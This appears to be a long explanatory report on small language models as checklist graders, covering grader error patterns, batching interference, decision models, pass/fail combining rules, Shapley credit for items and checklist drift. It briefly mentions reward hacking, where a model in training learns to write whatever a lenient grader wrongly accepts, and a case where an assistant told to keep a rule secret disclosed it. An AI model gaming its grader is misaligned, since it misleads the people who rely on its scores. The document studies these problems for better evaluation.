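In reports, graders scored higher on format and numbers than on facts and logic. Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.7 on format, 90.6 on numbers, 86.3 on facts and 83.9 on logic. The lease items test whether an answer states particular figures, so they belong to one of the easier types. In coding records, graders scored lowest on tool use and on rules the agent had to follow. GPT-OSS-20B scored 59.2 on tool use, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.8 on rules.

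Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a condensed version of a real case. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets and never to mention that rule. The user asks it to open a settings file and paste a payment key. The assistant refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. For this item, the grader must decide whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions in messages to the user. The grader answers yes because the assistant protected the key, but the right answer is no because the refusal disclosed the rule.

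To check this item correctly, a grader has to find the hidden rule, find what the user could see, and compare the two. Deciding whether the refusal was sensible is easier, but that is a different question.

Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the strongest graders' errors. Some graders accepted answers that had only part of the required content. For example, Qwen3.5-27B passed a table row that gave a study's market, period and main conclusion but lacked the three fields the item required. Other graders added their own requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

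Long outputs make these errors more likely because the evidence for one item can be in many places. To check a rule about tool use, a grader may have to inspect every tool call in the record, since a single violation is enough for a "no". One item required a coding agent to combine similar tests. GPT-5.4 identified some combined tests and passed the record, but missed the repetitive tests that remained.

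A grader may also pass a compound item, which joins several conditions, when the answer meets only some of them. Asked "Does the answer state an expense of $7,875 and an accrual of $4,875?", it may find the first figure and answer yes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the recurring mistakes of weak graders, along with treating implied content as explicit and accepting text on roughly the right topic. The usual remedy is to split the item. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) would have one item for naming George Washington as the first US president and another for saying that he served two terms.

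Other items depend on information the grader doesn't have. The same guidelines rule out "Mentions the capital city of Canada" but allow a version that names Ottawa. Some items have no fixed answer, such as one that requires the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date or source.

RuVerBench mostly leaves out compound items and items that need outside information. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or unverifiable. Graders will probably do worse on an unfiltered checklist.

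Graders also struggle to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight grader designs on 500 constructed pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. The graders compared each note with a transcript of the consultation. They scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, and random guessing would give 50%.

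Detection improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A pipeline with a separate check per fact flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, but the improvement is another reason to write items that name the required content.

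### When other items change the verdict

A grader can check several items in one request, but its verdict on one item may then depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. Earlier replies had a similar effect on RocketEval's small graders.

The researchers asked about each item alone and then about an answer's items together, up to ten at a time. They also changed the order of the items and mixed in items from unrelated conversations. The table gives results for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations with yes/no items.

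| Grader | Items with the same verdict alone and together | Answers with every verdict unchanged | Agreement with GPT-4.1, items alone | Agreement with GPT-4.1, items together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

Random variation doesn't explain the changes, since at least 98% of each model's verdicts stayed the same when the researchers repeated a request. The figures for whole answers are low partly because of the number of items. If each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all nine verdicts stay the same only 0.887⁹ ≈ 34% of the time.

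Interference shows that a grader is inconsistent, but not that checking items together is less accurate. The two smallest graders agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they saw all the items together, and the two larger ones slightly less often. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, so only human labels could show which way of checking is more accurate.

The proposed remedy is a training method called SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment). The grader writes an analysis and verdict for every item in one reply, which a program then splits by item. A second copy of the model, which changes only slowly during training, reads each piece with just that item in its prompt and computes the probability of each next word. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's, so the grader learns to discuss each item as if the others weren't there. Another term in the training objective preserves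 the format of the reply. The method needs no human labels because the model's own behaviour on single items is the target.

On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, SARA raised the share of answers with every score unchanged from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. The gains on HealthBench were smaller, from 22% to 34% for Qwen3-8B and from 34% to 38% for Qwen3-14B. The HealthBench test set has only about 50 conversations, so the gain for Qwen3-14B is two conversations. Training made Qwen3-8B more consistent but not more accurate, as measured by its agreement with GPT-4.1 on items checked together, which fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

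### Single items, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of batching against human labels, using a fifth of RuVerBench and six graders, the smallest being Qwen3.5-27B. On reports, putting two to four items in a request changed the graders' scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points. On coding records, putting four items in a request lowered the scores of Kimi K2.6 by 31 points, DeepSeek V4 Flash by 26 and GLM-5.1 by 23. Every grader did worse with four or five items.

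The exact losses are uncertain because this part of the test probably includes only about 30 coding cases labeled "no". Kimi, for example, lost less with five items than with four. But the losses are too large and widespread to dismiss. They also make sense, because a grader with five items has to search the same 49,000 tokens for five kinds of evidence.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found a similar loss of accuracy on much shorter texts. Their benchmark has 3,486 items about chatbot replies. When graders explained their verdicts, checking items one at a time instead of together raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. The comparison is biased towards single checks, though, because Pan and colleagues chose items on which four models had disagreed when checking whole lists, and took the labels for the easier ones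 from the models' later item-by-item verdicts.

Checking each item in a separate request may add less cost than the number of requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive commercial graders and found that separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as sending the whole rubric at once. That is a modest extra cost for removing interference between items when the answers are short and there are only a few items to check. Batching may save more on long records, but it also appears to lose more accuracy there.

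Majority voting on each item helps a little. In RuVerBench, taking the majority of five votes from the same grader changed report scores by at most about 1 point and coding scores by −0.1 to +4.3 points. Using more than five votes added little. As with votes on whole answers, a majority helps on items the grader usually gets right and hurts on the others. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the coding items, and nine votes lowered its score by 3.6 points.

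Some graders also vary too little for voting to matter. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of items across eight runs.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than extra votes. On coding records, a prompt requiring explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker graders are more sensitive to wording, so it makes sense to test several prompts on labelled items before choosing one for a small grader.

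### Graders and physicians

HealthBench tests graders against 60,896 physician verdicts on whether chatbot replies met items from a shared set of 34. The usual measure is macro-F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines the share of the grader's verdicts with that label that are correct and the share of true cases of that label that the grader finds.

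In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original grader, scored 0.707 on 3,000 of the replies, nearly the same as OpenAI's published 0.709. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the full test. Physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another in the same way.

An open grader can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves, but that is a low standard. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items, a kappa of 0.512. On 52 conversations that overlap with the original test, the graders scored 0.667–0.674 and the physicians 0.728, so how graders compare with physicians also depends on the sample. Deciding whether a medical reply handles an emergency referral properly takes more judgement than checking whether a lease answer states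 $7,875.

### Decision models

A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three cheap commercial language models. They used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels and divided into nine sets. Two of the sets use yes/no items. The table shows accuracy on those two and the cost of grading all nine.

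| Grader | Students' chemistry answers | HealthBench replies | Cost relative to Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% | 325 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% | 66 |

Jev graded everything in 29 seconds for about 6 cents. Across all nine sets, it was significantly worse than a language model in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and the Decider was significantly worse in 5. Both graders are cheap, but they aren't necessarily small. The Decider has 27 billion parameters, and TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's training data.

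Combining a decision model with a language model can save money but may not catch many more errors, even though the two work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade in which the decision model settles the cases it is confident about and a language model handles the rest. With the cheap language models, the cascade improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. It often matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

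Accuracy barely improved because the graders made the same mistakes. On the seven sets that use rating scales, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several human ratings.

In RuVerBench, the three strongest graders shared 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding records. This overlap is small but well above chance, since two graders that each get 8% of items wrong independently would share only about 4% of all the errors either one makes.

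Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics for clarity, without using human labels, made graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

### Small graders in reinforcement learning

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a grader checks a model's answers item by item, and the combined score becomes the reward. This takes a great many verdicts, so a small grader is attractive. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as graders and obtained their verdicts in three ways.

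Researchers got the grader's verdict in three ways. They had the grader write it, compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no" (as in RocketEval), or used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model after it has processed the item. Xie and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only the classifier. The table gives macro-F1 on science questions.

| Grader | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe |
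|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest models evidently contain useful information that doesn't appear in their replies. But the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements, including the mistaken ones. The written verdicts may also understate how well the graders judge, because replies in the wrong format counted as invalid. On answers from two other model families, the 1.7B probe's score fell to 0.741.

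Xie and colleagues then used the graders to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7B probe and to 0.594 with written verdicts from the 8B model, which took 10.7 times as much grading time. GPT-4o gave both these scores and the labels used to train the probe, which favours the probe. The 8B probe was the most accurate in the table but raised the score only to 0.506, possibly because it gave many answers nearly the same high reward, leaving the model little to learn from.

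A lenient grader can do more damage in training than in a one-off test, because the model learns to write whatever the grader wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a weak medical grader whose error rate on newly credited items rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong grader showed no such trend.

### How small is too small

No single parameter count separates graders that can check items from those that can't. On the easier part of Pan and colleagues' benchmark, balanced accuracy was 63.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 65.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 81.7% for Qwen3-8B. These models are almost the same size, but Qwen3 is newer. The scores are probably lower than on an ordinary checklist because the benchmark excludes every item on which its four labelling models agreed at once.

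Below 8 billion parameters, how researchers obtain the verdict matters a great deal. Xie and colleagues' second data set has more general questions and a fixed format of six items. With harder requirements given more weight, the 4B model's agreement with GPT-4o on this set was 79% when it wrote its verdicts and 89% when the researchers read its probabilities. The 0.6B model's agreement was 37% and 58%. A 4B grader may therefore be good enough for simple items, but this study used GPT-4o's labels. RuVerBench has human labels but includes no model that small.

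The length of the text also matters. Llama 3.1 8B was at chance on RuVerBench's long reports, and even Qwen3.5-9B has an average error rate of 28% on coding records of 49,000 tokens. But Llama 3.1 8B graded competition maths with 91% accuracy when Laddha and colleagues gave it the answer key. Checking whether a short lease answer states $7,875 is much more like grading maths with a key than searching a long report, so an old 8B model may be adequate for it.

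## How item answers become a pass or a fail

After a small grader answers the checklist items, a program has to combine its replies into one result. RocketEval averages them, and the average works for predicting which of two answers people will prefer. Someone who needs to know whether an answer is correct also has to decide how many "no" replies it can get and still pass.

### Combining rules

The invented answer to the lease question fails two of the three items. A second wrong answer gives the right expense of 7,875 but has an error in the final subtraction, so it fails only the accrual item. The weighted sum below uses the earlier weights of 1, 2 and 2.

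| Rule | Invented answer | Subtraction slip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All-must-pass | fail | fail |
| One failure allowed | fail | pass |

A mean or a weighted sum needs a pass mark to become a verdict, and the pass rate depends heavily on the mark chosen. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, 53.9% of runs pass at a mark of 75%, 31.7% at 85% and 7.4% at 95%. The ranking of the systems changes much less, with a correlation of 0.87 between the rankings at 85% and 95%. Pass rates from two benchmarks are comparable only if their pass rules match. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, avoids this problem by reporting the mean, the weighted score and the all-must-pass rate.

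An all-must-pass rule suits questions where one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional judgement, justifies the rule with the example of a financial model that uses the wrong discount rate. Such a model does harm however well its author explains it, and partial credit would mostly reward the explanation.

Even an empty answer can earn partial credit. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) presents 70 questions about spreadsheets, with 791 checklist items. Many items only forbid a specific error, or apply only if the answer mentions something, so an empty answer meets 263 of the 791, about a third. When an answer must meet every item to pass, as the benchmark requires, an empty answer passes no question.

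Some benchmarks mix the rules. KWBench gives a score of zero if an answer fails any mandatory item, and otherwise

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g and i are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" items that the answer meets. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives zero to a run that breaks the project's existing tests. It caps the score of a run that fails an essential item, for example at 0.60. For the lease question, the expense and the accrual would be mandatory and the annual figure optional.

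Making minor items optional also limits the harm from unreliable verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as graders of research reports, the two models gave the same verdict on 74% of the nice-to-have items and 81% of the more important ones. If every item had to pass, a single nice-to-have item could fail an answer.

### How errors multiply

Let fⱼ be the chance that the grader answers no to item j when the whole answer is correct. If these errors are independent, the chance that a correct answer passes every item is

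(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ).

If an answer must pass all ten items, and each item independently fails 5% of correct answers, the checklist passes only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct answers. It rejects the other 40% even though each item's error rate looks low. For the checklist to pass 95% of correct answers, each item could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of them.

The share of correct answers that pass depends on whether the items err independently. If all ten items failed the same correct answers, 95% would pass, and if no two items failed the same one, only 50% would.

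Requiring a yes on every item also helps a checklist catch wrong answers. Suppose the grader wrongly says yes 10% of the time when an answer doesn't meet an item. A wrong answer that fails one of the ten items passes only if the grader makes that mistake and also says yes to the other nine, a probability of 0.10 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 6%. Allowing one failed item would let both correct and wrong answers pass more often.

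| Rule | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed, one item broken | Wrong answers passed, two items broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-pass | 60% | 6% | 1% |
| One failure allowed | 91% | 66% | 13% |

Allowing one failed item passes most of the correct answers that would otherwise fail, but it also passes two thirds of the wrong answers that violate only one item. It does less harm when a typical mistake violates several items, as leaving out the nine months does in the lease question.

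In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, the grader wrongly failed 16 of the 202 items that human annotators had passed (8%) and wrongly passed 12 of the 76 they had failed (16%). These rates may differ in ordinary use because the researchers chose the sample partly by the grader's own verdicts. They didn't compare grades for whole tasks. But if an answer had to pass all ten items on a checklist, and the grader wrongly failed items independently at the 8% rate, only about 44% of correct answers would pass.

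Grading errors affect how to read low scores on strict benchmarks. The best model in GDP.xlsx, Gemini 4 Argon, passes 38.3% of attempts. Questions have about 11 items on average and as many as 30. If the grader wrongly failed 5% of correct items, a flawless model would pass only 57% of the time on questions with 11 items and 21% on those with 30. The benchmark's grader can open the spreadsheet and run code, so it may make far fewer errors, but any false fails still limit how high a model can score.

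Extra items can help when the verdict comes from a mean or a weighted sum, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* shows that adding uncorrelated items to a weighted sum lowers an upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict, provided that each item carries some information about quality. Medical examiners face the same trade-off. Onishi et al. (2018), in *Combining Scores Based on Compensatory and Noncompensatory Scoring Rules*, studied four-part assessments of whether doctors in training could work unsupervised. The reliability of the pass/fail decision was 0.33 when a trainee had to pass every part, and 0.86 when a good result in one part could make up for a poor one in another. The more reliable rule can still wrongly pass a trainee who fails an essential part.

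The exact weights given to items in a sum seem to matter little. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the item verdicts fixed and tried four ways of weighting them. Across the four, people preferred the higher-scoring answer of a pair in 72–73% of cases with one grader and 71–73% with another. The test had no pass mark, and changing a pass mark can have a far larger effect.

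### Security reports with planted flaws

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested whether a checklist's strictness comes from its items, the rule for combining the answers or the grader. They invented twelve cloud computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two security problems that a report should mention. In one system, a folder of payroll files is open to the public, and the storage account that holds it keeps no access logs. They wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with one flaw each: a missed problem, an invented one, a problem attributed to the wrong resource or an exaggerated impact.

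The graders were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, from the cheapest to the most expensive tier of Anthropic's main family. Each saw the inventory and the report. One checklist had six hand-written items per system, and another had twelve items that Opus wrote from the inventory. The table shows the share of correct reports that Sonnet passed.

| How Sonnet received the items | Hand-written items | Generated items |
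|---|---|---|
| Checklist, all-must-pass | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each item scored 1 to 5, all must reach 4 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Sonnet caught every flawed report in all six cases. Changing the grader made little difference. The three models passed 96–100% of the correct reports with the hand-written checklist and 0–4% with the generated one. One report is worth about four points, so the models differed by only about one report on each checklist.

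Correct reports failed because the generated items required things that the task didn't, such as advice to close the public folder. The graders were right that the reports contained no such advice, so a better grader can't fix this problem.

Without a checklist, all three graders passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports that missed a problem (75% for Opus, 83% for Haiku and 100% for Sonnet). They could have compared each report with the inventory, but the prompt didn't tell them to check for completeness.

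With a generic scale, whether a report passed depended on which model graded it. When a report had to score 5 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The models apparently differ in how readily they give top marks.

A checklist can grow without failing more correct reports. As the hand-written checklist grew from two items to four and then six, the share of flawed reports Sonnet caught rose from 52% to 74% and then 100%, while it passed 95.8% of the correct ones at each length. By contrast, a checklist of only the four most important generated items passed just 20.8% of the correct reports.

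For later experiments, the researchers extended the set to 108 reports, 36 of them correct, and used a shorter generated checklist with about eight items per system. Under the all-must-pass rule, this checklist passed 5.6% of the correct reports. Allowing one failed item raised this to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording the items left it at 5.6%.

However, allowing one failed item would make a good checklist much less effective. In the payroll example, the hand-written checklist catches five flawed reports, but four of them fail only one item and would pass under that rule. Removing the unnecessary items is better, because an answer still fails if it fails any remaining item.

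Asgari and colleagues also multiplied the items' pass rates within each system, which predicted the overall share of correct reports that passed to within 2 points. This is weaker evidence for independent errors than it seems, because each system has only three correct reports and an unnecessary item often fails all three. When that happens, the product and the actual pass rate are both zero, whether or not the other errors are independent.

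All three graders also come from one model family, and on a later sample their item verdicts agreed 97–98% of the time. The small open graders in the previous section differed far more on harder items, so the finding that the choice of grader hardly matters probably doesn't apply to them.

### When a checklist does worse than a holistic verdict

The same researchers tested generic checklists on two datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries that are consistent or inconsistent with a conversation. RAGTruth contains news summaries and answers based on retrieved passages, labeled as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Opus wrote ten items for each dataset in order of importance, and Sonnet graded 146 summaries and 160 responses under all-must-pass. Each cell gives the share of good outputs passed, the share of bad ones caught and the balanced accuracy.

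| Grading method | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic verdict | 91% / 76% / 84% | 81% / 88% / 84% |
| 3 items | 86% / 77% / 82% | 78% / 93% / 85% |
| 6 items | 80% / 81% / 80% | 56% / 96% / 76% |
| 10 items | 77% / 84% / 80% | 41% / 95% / 68% |

Only the three-item checklist on RAGTruth had higher balanced accuracy than the holistic verdict, and the difference was less than a percentage point. The ten-item checklist caught 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful responses than the holistic verdict, but passed only about half as many faithful ones.

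One RAGTruth question asks why the company Oracle has two chief executives. A faithful answer explains that the founder stepped down and names his two successors. This answer failed two checklist items, one against inferences that go beyond the source and one against unsupported answers, although the passages plainly point to its explanation. Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed the item against inferences.

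When Sonnet read the same ten items as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses, because a single doubtful inference no longer decided the result. Unlike the lease items, these items contain no facts specific to the question, so they added nothing that wasn't already in the source.

Revising the items using human labels fixed much of the problem. Opus was given 48 responses with their human labels (faithful or unfaithful) and Sonnet's verdicts, then rewrote the RAGTruth items. On the other 112 responses, the share of faithful ones that passed rose from 43% to 71%, while the share of unfaithful ones caught fell only from 91% to 89%.

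### Why accuracy can hide an overly strict checklist

An earlier section showed that a lenient grader looks accurate when most answers are correct. An overly strict checklist looks accurate when most are wrong. If s is the share of flawed answers in the test set, then

accuracy = (1 − s) × (share of correct answers passed) + s × (share of flawed answers caught).

The shorter generated checklist passes 5.6% of correct security reports and fails 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy is 0.1 × 5.6% + 0.9 × 98.6% ≈ 89%. If half are flawed, its accuracy is 52%. A program that failed every report would be 90% accurate in the first case and 50% in the second.

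On the same reports, the hand-written checklist passes 97.2% of the correct ones and catches 83.3% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy is 90% on a balanced set but 85% when 90% of the reports are flawed. Someone choosing by accuracy on the mostly flawed set would pick the checklist that rejects nearly everything.

Researchers often have good reason to collect extra failures. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), the grader in use rejected only 2–4% of the generated exam questions. A random sample of a few hundred questions would have included too few rejections to measure agreement, so the researchers added more rejected questions. As a result, the raw agreement figures describe a much worse set of questions than the real one.

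*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how accuracy can mislead when most of the runs being graded are failures. Of its 62 agent runs, 52 had failed. The proposed grader wrongly passed 6 of these and an older method passed 9, so accuracy rose from 73% with the older method to 77% with the new one. But both methods also rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs, and rejecting all 62 runs would have been 84% accurate. Balanced accuracy was 54% for the proposed grader and 51% for the older method, barely better than guessing.

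### Credit and blame for each item

When a checklist rejects too many correct answers, its owner needs to know which items are responsible. Counting the answers that fail each item is a poor guide, because an answer that fails three items is counted three times. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the items and the result is a failed answer.

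Suppose an answer fails a set F of items. Add the checklist's items one at a time in random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first member of F arrives, and each member is equally likely to arrive first. So each item in F receives

1 / (number of items in F)

and every other item receives nothing. For a wrong answer, this share is credit for the catch. For a correct answer, it is blame for the false fail. A general Shapley calculation has to consider every possible combination of items, but under all-must-pass one pass through the recorded verdicts is enough.

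This example uses four answers and the three lease items, A for the annual expense, B for the 2023 expense and C for the accrual. The last answer is correct but gives the 2023 figures without first showing how the payments were spread.

| Answer | Items failed | Share for each failed item |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answer (nine months left out) | B, C | ½ credit |
| Subtraction slip | C | 1 credit |
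| Wrong total for the payments | A, B, C | ⅓ credit |
| Correct, with the annual figure left out | A | 1 blame |

Item A gets ⅓ credit and 1 blame, B gets ⅚ credit, and C gets 1⅚ credit. The credits add up to 3, the number of wrong answers caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of correct answers failed. Deleting A would let the correct answer pass, and every wrong answer would still be caught. Deleting C would let the subtraction pass, because no other item caught it. Asgari and colleagues call a catch made by only one item a unique catch.

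On these four answers, B could be deleted too, because C fails every answer that B fails. But a later answer might give a wrong expense and a correct accrual, and only B would fail it. An item may get little or no credit just because the test set lacks the mistake it checks for. Its credit also depends on the other items, so it needs recalculating after each deletion.

The method assumes that the grader's reply to an item doesn't depend on which other items are present. This held well for Sonnet, which changed 2.1–3.5% of its replies when items were added or removed, about as many as when the researchers repeated a run. Other items are more likely to affect a small grader's replies, so it's better to send each item separately when using one to calculate credit.

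### Checklist drift

Asgari and colleagues found that asking a strong model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguity can gradually change what the checklist tests. They call this drift. In their study, Claude models revised two checklists over four rounds without seeing any labels.

The two checklists were a hand-written one and a generated one that Opus had corrected after seeing 36 labelled reports. The labels showed that advice on fixing problems was optional, and Opus added an item to check whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory. The corrected checklist passed 83% of the correct reports and failed all twelve reports that left out a weakness the researchers had added to the inventory and the item writers had never seen.

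| Reviser | Hand-written checklist: correct reports passed | Corrected checklist: unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 6% and 11% | 25% and 8% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Opus, fixed number of items | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

The revisers made the hand-written checklist too strict, mainly by adding requirements for advice. In the corrected checklist, they weakened the item about other weaknesses. Opus deleted it as vague, Sonnet replaced it with a fixed list of expected problems, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected reply into the item.

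Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame, so the models mostly removed items that did no measurable harm, many of which were useful.

Drift also appeared on human-labelled data. After one round of review, the pass rate fell from 71% to 46% for faithful RAGTruth responses and from 78% to 55% for consistent SummEdits summaries. The reviser of the SummEdits items wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit", but those clauses had come from the human labels.

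Tests written by the same model don't reveal the problem. When the model wrote test reports, graded them and revised its checklist items, the verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round. The checklist still passed only 5.6% of the correct real reports, because the model had included the unnecessary advice in its own examples of good reports.

Agreement among graders doesn't reveal it either, because the rewritten rubrics in *Agreement Without Alignment* made graders agree more with one another but not with people.

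### A gate for revisions

To prevent drift, Asgari and colleagues review each proposed change the way a software team reviews changes to code. Their gate applies these rules:

- Keep any item that has a unique catch.
- Reject a new item that fails any correct labelled answer.
- Reject a rewrite that loses a unique catch or adds a false fail.
- Don't let a model delete or rewrite items that came from people or from labelled answers.

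The researchers replayed ten series of revisions that had drifted. With the gate, nine of the ten checklists stayed within 5 points of their starting quality. The last rule matters because some mistakes are rare. Each system had only one report with an unforeseen omission, and the researchers withheld each report's label while scoring it. When they withheld that report's label, the item that caught the omission appeared to have no unique catch, so the credit rules alone allowed the model to delete it.

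In the one failure, Sonnet had rewritten that item so heavily that the program treated it as new. The new version wrongly failed some correct reports, and the share that passed fell from 75% to 58%.

A simpler test, which accepted a whole revision only if results on labelled reports didn't get noticeably worse, did nearly as well as the full gate. It rejected every revision in nine of the ten series. It failed in the tenth because the labelled reports came from only four of the systems and the damage was in the others, where the share of correct reports passed fell from 96% to 71%. On RAGTruth, both methods kept the corrected checklist at or close to its starting quality. On SummEdits, unrestricted revision would have cut the share of good summaries passed from 78% to 59%. The full gate prevented about half of that loss, and the simpler test prevented none of it.

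A person can apply most of these rules by hand when the checklist is short. Allowing the model only to delete or merge items reduces the risk further but doesn't remove it. On SummEdits, merging produced long items and lowered the pass rate for good summaries from 78% to 71%.

### Validating a checklist

A checklist can fail a correct answer because the grader misread the answer or because an item requires something unnecessary. Finding both problems takes human labels on individual items, which show whether the grader answered them correctly, and on whole answers, which show whether the items and the combining rule lead to the right verdict. The generated security checklist would do well on item labels alone, since its graders were right that the advice was missing.

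Each item also needs two error rates of its own: how often the grader marks yes when the answer doesn't meet the item (false accepts) and no when it does (false rejects). In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured both for Claude Haiku 4.5. He built 210 short science answers from known statements and gave each question a ten-item checklist, so he knew the right verdict on every item.

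Haiku wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing statements and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. In one case, it accepted a statement about a refrigerator's expansion valve although the answer never mentioned a valve. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a sensible first step.

Graders can also be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three strong models were stricter than human experts when checking items about research plans. The direction of the errors has to be measured for each grader and task, because one wrongly failed item fails the whole answer under an all-must-pass rule but only lowers the score under a mean.

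Measured accuracy also depends on how unreadable replies are counted. Haiku's replies for 30 of Zhu's 210 answers didn't contain ten usable verdicts, and Zhu's error rates leave these out. With a pass mark of five items out of ten, Haiku's pass/fail decisions were 92.8% accurate on the readable replies, but 79.5% accurate if every unreadable reply counts as an error.

Testing an item on a small sample can't rule out an error rate high enough to make the whole checklist fail many correct answers. If an item fails none of 50 correct answers, the true rate at which it fails correct answers could still be nearly 6%, and ten independent items at that rate would pass only about 55% of correct answers. It is worth measuring how often the final verdict fails correct answers, as well as testing each item.

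*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, sets a useful standard for accepting a grader. The grader must agree with the majority of experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another on average, and it must reach an F1 score of at least 0.80 on failed items. The F1 requirement guards against a grader that looks good only because it passes most items. The chosen grader had a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.43 among the experts, and an F1 of 0.82 on 190 item verdicts.

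It can be tempting to skip the labels and calculate a reliability coefficient from the grader's verdicts alone. A common one for yes/no tests is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

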